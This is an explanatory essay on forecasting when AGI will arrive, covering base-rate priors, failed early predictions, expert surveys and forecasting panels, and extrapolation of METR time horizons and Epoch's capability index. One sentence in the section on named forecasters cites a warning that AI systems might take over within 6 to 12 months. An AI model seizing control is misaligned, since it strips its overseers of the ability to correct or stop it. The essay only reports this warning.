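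3. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* failures, low values of *p* are therefore more plausible than high ones, and the probability density of *p* becomes (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.
4. For a given *p*, the chance that the next *m* years also fail is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. Averaging this over the density from step 3 gives

P(no success in *m* more years) = ∫₀¹ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

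5. Subtract the result from 1:

P(success within *m* more years) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Historians usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 70 years without success, so the rule gives a 10/(70 + 10 + 1) = 10/81, or about 12%, chance of success by the end of 2036. It gives even odds of success within another 71 years.

Applied in 1956, before any failures, the rule gives too high a chance of success: 50% in the first year and 10/11, or 91%, within ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, and that people knew this before AI research began. He compares the rule to guessing that a building finished a month ago will probably stand for about another month. The 12% figure comes from updating the same starting estimate on 70 years of failure,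 so it is probably too high as well.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a more sensible first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. If that chance is 1/*N*, the formula becomes

P(success within *m* more years) = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Another parameter controls how fast failures lower the estimate. The formula uses Davidson's usual value for it, and he found that other reasonable values change the answer little when the first-trial probability is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success within ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

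| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Every row uses the same 70 failures, but the answers differ by a factor of 13, so most of the forecast comes from a number that somebody had to choose.

Davidson chose 1/300 as his central value, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, after looking at four kinds of precedent. He gave most weight to scientific fields that set out to build an ambitious but feasible technology. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to succeed, but they leave out the fields that failed, so he settled on a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. The rarity of technologies that transformed work and society suggests a figure below 1/130.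 He also considered how many of the transformative technologies scientists are now pursuing could plausibly arrive in a decade, which suggests a figure below 1/100. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The start date matters much less when the first-trial probability is low. Someone who thinks earlier attempts had no real chance might start the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. This raises the ten-year probability from 12% to 27% under Laplace's rule, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

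A trial also doesn't have to be a year. Davidson tried two alternatives:

- **Researcher effort.** A trial is a 1% increase in all the years of work that AI researchers have ever done. Davidson set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. AI was growing at about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so it got through trials faster. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.
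- **Computing power.** A trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson expected this quantity to grow very quickly, and his central estimate rose to 15%. (Compute-based models examine the link between computing power and ability in much more detail.)

Davidson then combined the three versions, reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gave less weight to any version that had predicted AGI before 2020. In 2021 he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He calculated that the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, so the 8% figure is now out of date.

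A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, an explainer of the framework, calls the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" and there is no sensible probability to give it. Davidson's report partly answers this. The trials are a convenient way to describe a spread of beliefs about the total effort AGI will take, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds that it takes no more than 299 years. Davidson also simulated a more realistic process in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the simple version's, provided both gave the same chance of success in the first century. But the commenter is right that the first-trial probability is hard to defend, and refining the mathematics won't change that.

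### What early forecasters predicted

In the best-known failed forecast, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" (*The shape of automation for men and management*, 1965). Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early forecasts against their original texts, dates the prediction to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines were still far from that ability in both years.

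Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if one party is better at everything. He expected people to keep work involving rough terrain, face-to-face service and some kinds of open-ended problem solving. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that these predictions about the division of labor "hold up remarkably well." But comparative advantage determines who does a job, and Simon's sentence was about what machines could do. That prediction was wrong, so it still counts as a failure for anyone predicting strong AGI.

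Simon had also predicted in 1957, with Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In an email exchange published as Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Other pioneers were similarly optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be taking over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article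 calls Alan Turing "Ronald," which is a reason to doubt its accuracy.

Some of their contemporaries were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later, according to Muehlhauser. Most respondents therefore expected it too early, but far fewer were as optimistic as Simon.

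### Do the dates always stay twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They collected 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. About a third of the dates (34 of the 95) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

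Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on expert authority*, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. They agree that this was an error. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

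The sample has other problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 entries, which leaves out duplicates, as well as surveys that the original had counted as single predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these entries came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

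Even a perfect sample with this pattern would not prove that forecasters were foolish. If the chance of success were known to be 3.5% every year, the median wait would be about 20 years in 1960, in 1990 and today. But forecasters would be wrong to keep believing in the 3.5% after decades of failure. Laplace's rule lowers the yearly chance after each failure, which lengthens the median wait.

### How much the failures count against a forecast today

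The claim that people have wrongly predicted AGI for decades is weaker than it seems, and so is the inference skeptics often draw from it, that today's predictions are probably wrong too.

Part of the relevant history is the failure so far to build AGI. In Davidson's framework, 70 years of failure lower a first-trial probability of 1/300 only to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. The failures are strong evidence only against the view that AGI would come quickly. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next ten years can't justify that estimate by the past failures alone, and must have thought from the start that AGI was extraordinarily hard.

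The other part is the record of bad predictions. Evidence counts against a claim when it would be less likely if the claim were true. Simon would have made the same mistake in 1960 whether AGI was going to arrive in 2030 or in 2130, so his mistake hardly helps us choose between those dates. A skeptic who relied on failed predictions would have been misled about chess in 1996. Predictions of a computer champion had been failing for almost forty years, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov the following year.

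The old failures do count against forecasting by intuition. The early forecasters had no trend to extrapolate and little idea how much computing power they would need. Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas; by Muehlhauser's account, a smartphone from 2015 is 2.9 million times faster. Armstrong and Sotala note that people become good at judgments when they get quick feedback, which AGI forecasters never get. People who expect AI to succeed soon are also more likely to enter the field, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that this selection effect could bias experts' dates by decades. A researcher who names a year by intuition today deserves as much doubt as Simon did. A forecast based on measurements has to be judged on those measurements and on the accuracy of forecasts made since 2020.

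### When measurement should replace the base rate

Davidson designed his prior for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. This person would know nothing about GPT-6 Astra or the Navier–Stokes proof. Davidson warned in 2021 that the method probably overstated the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the systems of the time were so far from it. Now that systems are much more capable, ignoring what they can do is likely to make the estimate too low.

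The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, shows how poorly a base rate can account for such a change. Armstrong and Sotala used it as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because it needed a new insight. At the start of 2026, after 166 years without a proof, Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 168 chance that one would appear that year. A proof made with AI arrived in November. One such unlikely event can't discredit the rule, but the rule counted only the years without a proof and couldn't account for AI starting to work on the problem.

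Davidson would set the base rate aside when forecasters can measure what fraction of the way to a goal a technology has come and how fast it is progressing. They could do this for the number of transistors on a chip, because it grew steadily for decades and they could name the count they were waiting for in advance. For AI, Sarma and colleagues find predictive value in trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws, which are the regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance. But forecasters disagree about what level on any of these measures would amount to strong AGI, so the base rate should still influence the forecast somewhat.

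A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence using odds. Suppose, for illustration, that today's evidence is 20 times as likely if strong AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. Davidson's 2.6% is odds of 10 to 369. Multiplying by 20 gives 200 to 369, or 35%. Laplace's 12% becomes 74%. If the evidence were 200 times as likely, the results would be 84% and 97%, so the choice of prior matters less as the evidence gets stronger. The multiplication is valid only if the prior doesn't already include the evidence. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's computing-power version and then raises the estimate because computing power has grown counts that growth twice.

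## Read expert surveys, forecasting panels and individual forecasts

Base rates leave out what specialists know about current AI systems. A forecaster can add some of that knowledge by looking at what AI researchers, experienced forecasters and company leaders expect. Their dates for something like AGI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they disagree and partly because of how the question was worded, which milestone people had in mind and who chose to answer.

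### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 15% took part. In October 2025, AI Impacts wrote in its *FAQ* that the 2024 results would come "soon", but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 wave as the latest large survey. The forecast dates in the 2023 wave reflect what researchers thought a year after ChatGPT came out.

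Grace and colleagues randomly assign each respondent to one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, people say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 for full automation of labor). Both formats give three points on a cumulative curve for each person. The analysts fit a two-parameter gamma distribution to each person's points by minimizing the squared differences between the curve and the stated probabilities, then average the fitted probabilities across people for each year.

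| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 curves reach 10% much earlier, in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the analysis with different curves and a different kind of average. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always match three points, and some of the fits are poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. Even so, using curves that pass through all three points hardly changes the group's result. Averaging obscures more than the curve fitting does, because respondents' answers on full automation by 2080 or 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average is therefore a middle position that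 few of them hold.

Some of the survey's answers now look outdated. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI solved such a problem in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent also gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The same people would probably give earlier dates today, but no published survey is large enough to show how much earlier.

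### How the wording changes the date

The question's format alone changes the forecast date for HLMI by 17 years. Grace and colleagues found that people who named a year for each probability gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while people who named a probability for each year gave a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The raw answers show a similar gap before any curve fitting. The median person in the first group put a 50% chance 20 years away. In the second group, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

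The formats were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs before the survey. Anchoring may explain part of the difference, because people asked for the probability "within 10 years" start from a short period and a small probability, while people asked for the year of a 90% chance start from near-certainty. Neither format is obviously right, and the published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

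The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is four times as large. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave a median chance of 30% to HLMI within 20 years and 2% to full automation.

Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questionnaires besides the definitions. First, people who forecast full automation had already estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They had also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give later dates, and the HLMI group was not asked to do this. Second, only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That instruction should make their dates a little earlier, but not by decades.

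The most likely explanation is that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. Changing the wording changed the answer by 69 years, while seven years of AI progress, including the release of ChatGPT, changed the HLMI date by only 14. A forecaster who quotes "2047" as the view of AI researchers is giving the answer to one version of the question, which Adamczewski found writers have reported far more often than the other.

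Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions, treating them as attempts to measure the same belief. Taking the median respondent at each date, he gets a 20% chance of full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048. The combined result is a fair summary of the survey, although he is only moderately confident that it improves on separate results. Its dates are probably too late for strong AGI, because both milestones include surgery, wiring houses and other physical work that strong AGI doesn't have to do.

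Grace and colleagues also tried an indirect method. They asked people how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, or about 2042. An advantage of this method is that respondents only had to judge a field they knew. But reaching human level in each area separately is not the same as building one general system.

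### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions every month to a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Multiplying the median expert's conditional chances by 0.8, the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, gives the overall chances:

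| By the end of | Chance if most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that it will happen, with a median date of 2047 if it does, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

These conversions are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate lists of answers, and the person who gave the median answer on one list may not have given it on the other. Suppose three experts give chances of 95%, 80% and 30% that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that it arrives by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The error disappears if the people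 who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest. That seems a natural combination, so the true figures are probably not far from those in the table.

A larger uncertainty arises because the panelists are forecasting when panelists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. A majority could take years to accept that a system qualifies, especially when the test covers every desk job in the economy. Some panelists may expect the definition to remain in dispute even after such a system is on sale. Either would make the dates later than the same people's dates for AGI itself. A panel could also declare AGI too early, but that seems less likely with such a demanding standard.

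Asking panelists to predict their colleagues' answers has caused confusion before. An early report on the panel stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized this presentation. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would pick that scenario as the closest match. Someone certain that 23% of colleagues will pick it gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will, although they hold very different views of the future. The institute changed the wording of its report. The AGI question in wave 8 asks for a probability, so it avoids this problem.

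The wave is recent for an expert survey, but panelists answered four months before OpenAI released Astra and half a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Metaculus

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's estimates respond to news within days. The strong version of its AGI question, which requires a robot to assemble a model car, opened in August 2020.

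| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | |
| 2023 | 2039 | |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | Starts in 2029 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The 2020 and February 2026 figures come from 80,000 Hours, and the 2023 and early 2025 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The October 2025 figures and the mid-2026 distribution come from Metaculus itself. The distribution combines forecasts from about 1,900 people. The mid-2026 median for the weak version of the question was September 2027.

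Forecasters brought the date forward by about four decades in six years, though they pushed it back by about two years during 2025 before bringing it forward again. The middle half of the distribution narrowed from almost 17 years in October 2025 to less than nine by mid-2026, so they had also become more confident about the timing. They still gave a 25% chance that the milestone would arrive after October 2036.

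The question's conditions don't match strong AGI well, so the forecast is more useful for showing how quickly well-informed people have changed their minds than for predicting when strong AGI will arrive.

### What named forecasters expect

Individual forecasters usually explain their dates in more detail than survey respondents do, and can be held accountable for them. They also mean different things by a "timeline". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, lists six meanings, from the creation of a system with particular abilities to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, but a takeover is a different event from the arrival of AGI, even though people discuss the two together.

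| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
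| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields | 2026 or 2027, or not long after |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all of people's cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
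| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has changed his forecasts the most in the past year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for an Automated Coder, a lower bar than the milestones in the table, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group barely changed its dates in August, but in November Lifland and colleagues brought them forward sharply, mainly because of a METR report on how fast Anthropic was making progress. Their November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. The 35–65% for TED-AI is the range across the group's members, so at least one of them thinks AI will more likely than not outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028.

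Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of this change but thinks some people are overreacting. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Amodei and Hassabis, who run Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave their forecasts together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei had predicted a year earlier that Nobel-level AI would arrive by 2026 or 2027, and he said that prediction would not turn out to be far wrong. Hassabis repeated his earlier estimate of even odds.

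At the beginning of 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Two weeks later, Erdil gave his numbers in a debate on Patel's podcast. He has seen the same results and still expects a longer wait.

Some of the gap between these forecasts comes from different definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good only at AI research, so Kokotajlo's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different events. But TED-AI and Erdil's expert-beating AI are very similar, and the forecasters still disagree about when to expect them. Erdil gives about a 20% chance before 2029, while Lifland and colleagues give at least 35% for a deadline one year earlier. Long timelines also have more support than the table suggests,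 because the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives only about a 20% chance by 2039.

One reason for the imbalance is that people who expect a long wait seldom publish a date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who have given at least two precise dates for roughly the same milestone, and notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions or update the ones they make. Skeptics who think the question is premature have no median to report, so a list of named dates leans early even if no one on it has made a mistake.

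### Who answers, and why it matters

A survey can mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation, and said the 15% response rate was low enough to allow this. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that respondents received $50, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts can't have made up much of the sample.

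Her team also compared the researchers who took part with those who were invited. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. Correcting for their lower response rate would move the date earlier, while critics of the survey usually suspect that a correction would move it later. On the whole the defense succeeds, and selection seems to be a smaller problem for this survey than the wording of its questions.

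Other groups are much more narrowly selected. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth. The companies attract people who already expect AGI soon, but their staff also see unreleased models that academics can't, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributes to the difference in views.

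Even forecasters with strong track records have given very different timelines for AGI. 80,000 Hours compares two such groups, both of which used Metaculus's definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance that it would arrive by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which explains part of the difference. The rest could be because Samotsvety knew more about AI or because it attracts people who think AI is important.

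Company leaders have the clearest conflict of interest, since a near date for AGI helps them raise money and hire. 80,000 Hours counts this against them but doesn't dismiss them, because they know most about the next generation of systems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that what they said would happen in six months mostly happened in six to 18. That is a good reason not to dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship, but it is weaker support for their AGI dates, because leaders can see most of what their company will release in the next six months but can't see as clearly what will happen by 2030. Their six-month forecasts mostly took up to three times as long as predicted, and a four-year forecast that slipped threefold would take twelve years.

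The criticism that respondents put in little effort applies mainly to the surveys. AI Impacts told participants in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to expect about 15 minutes of questions and asked for their "current best guesses". The 2023 version was very similar, and respondents had to answer questions about timelines, specific tasks and social consequences in one sitting. Grace accepts that the answers are rough and often inconsistent. But she argues that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. The team also tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered.

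Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can be accurate even when most of them are poor. A larger sample helps when some people guess too early and others too late, but not when everyone shares the same error, as with the framing effects. Ten times as many respondents would still have put full automation decades after HLMI.

The named forecasters may also share errors, because they read the same reports and one another's posts. FutureSearch found that most of those it tracks brought their dates forward between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Amodei and several others then pushed theirs back, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Good forecasters should move together to some extent, since new evidence reached all of them at the same time. But several of them also work together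 at the AI Futures Project, and a dozen such forecasts carry much less information than a dozen independent ones. When most of them move after a single METR report, a forecaster who has already accounted for the report should not count their new dates as further evidence.

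## Extrapolate measured capability

Because researchers' answers about AGI shift with the wording of the question, many forecasters prefer to extrapolate from test results. Ordinary benchmarks are hard to extrapolate from because scores can't rise above 100%, models approach that ceiling sooner after each new test comes out, and 60% on one test may be a much greater achievement than 60% on another. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project, which uses METR's results in its forecasts, calls the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

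### How the time-horizon method works

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. It isn't the time the model itself spends working, which is usually several times shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths that a program can score. The original 170 included picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds), converting data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).
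2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For 21 tasks without timings, researchers estimated the length.
3. Run each model on the same tasks, about eight times each, inside an agent loop. Record every run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

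P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

5. Read off the horizon. Here *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes has a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task, because the curve of success rate against task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

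Kwa and colleagues then plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. They trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon but leaves the rate much the same.

### From minutes to 27 hours

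The trend has sped up since then, although the estimates depend on which models and tasks analysts include. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) already saw the doubling time shortening. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This change alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because older models did worse on the new tasks and most of the recent ones did better.

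| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | About 185 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | About 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Current rate | About 110 days (3.6 months) |

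Soon even the enlarged test could not reliably measure the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

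METR therefore built new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025.

One earlier extrapolation has held up well. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. By March she thought this much too conservative. The November result is close to her original median, but METR measured it on different tasks, so it is an imperfect test of the forecast.

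### Extrapolating from 27 hours

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target/27)

A work month of 167 hours is about 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. A work year of 2,000 hours is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. Counting from November 2026:

| Target at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
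| 167 hours | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The two rates are reasonable limits for a simple calculation. The horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months after March 2025, doubling every 4.2 months on average, which falls between the two rates. Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025 and estimated that the horizon would reach one month around mid-2029 on the long-run trend, but as early as 2027 or even late 2026 on the faster trend of 2024 and 2025.

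These dates are estimates of when a model might complete half of a set of month-long or year-long *software* tasks, given clear instructions and a program to score the result. They are not estimates of when strong AGI will arrive. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees take roughly that long to learn the job and start being useful, so a model with that horizon might also be able to pick up the background it needs. They distinguished this from AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people at any month-long task.

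Strong AGI could even arrive before models reach a one-work-year time horizon on software tasks. METR counts only coherent tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks. Few jobs include a single task that takes a year in this sense. A model that could reliably do any month-long office task would probably already qualify as strong AGI.

Even a large error in the measured horizon would postpone the dates by a few years at most, as long as the growth rate holds. If the 27 hours were ten times too high for the work a forecaster cares about, correcting it would add 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. An error in the growth rate is more serious because it affects every later doubling.

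### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a broader measure that doesn't rely on timing people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho and colleagues described the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

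where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best match all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The curve belongs to the same family as METR's, but the difficulty comes from how models score and not from human working time.

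According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen by less than three points in the ten weeks between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. One good release isn't enough to establish a new trend, but there is no slowdown in these figures.

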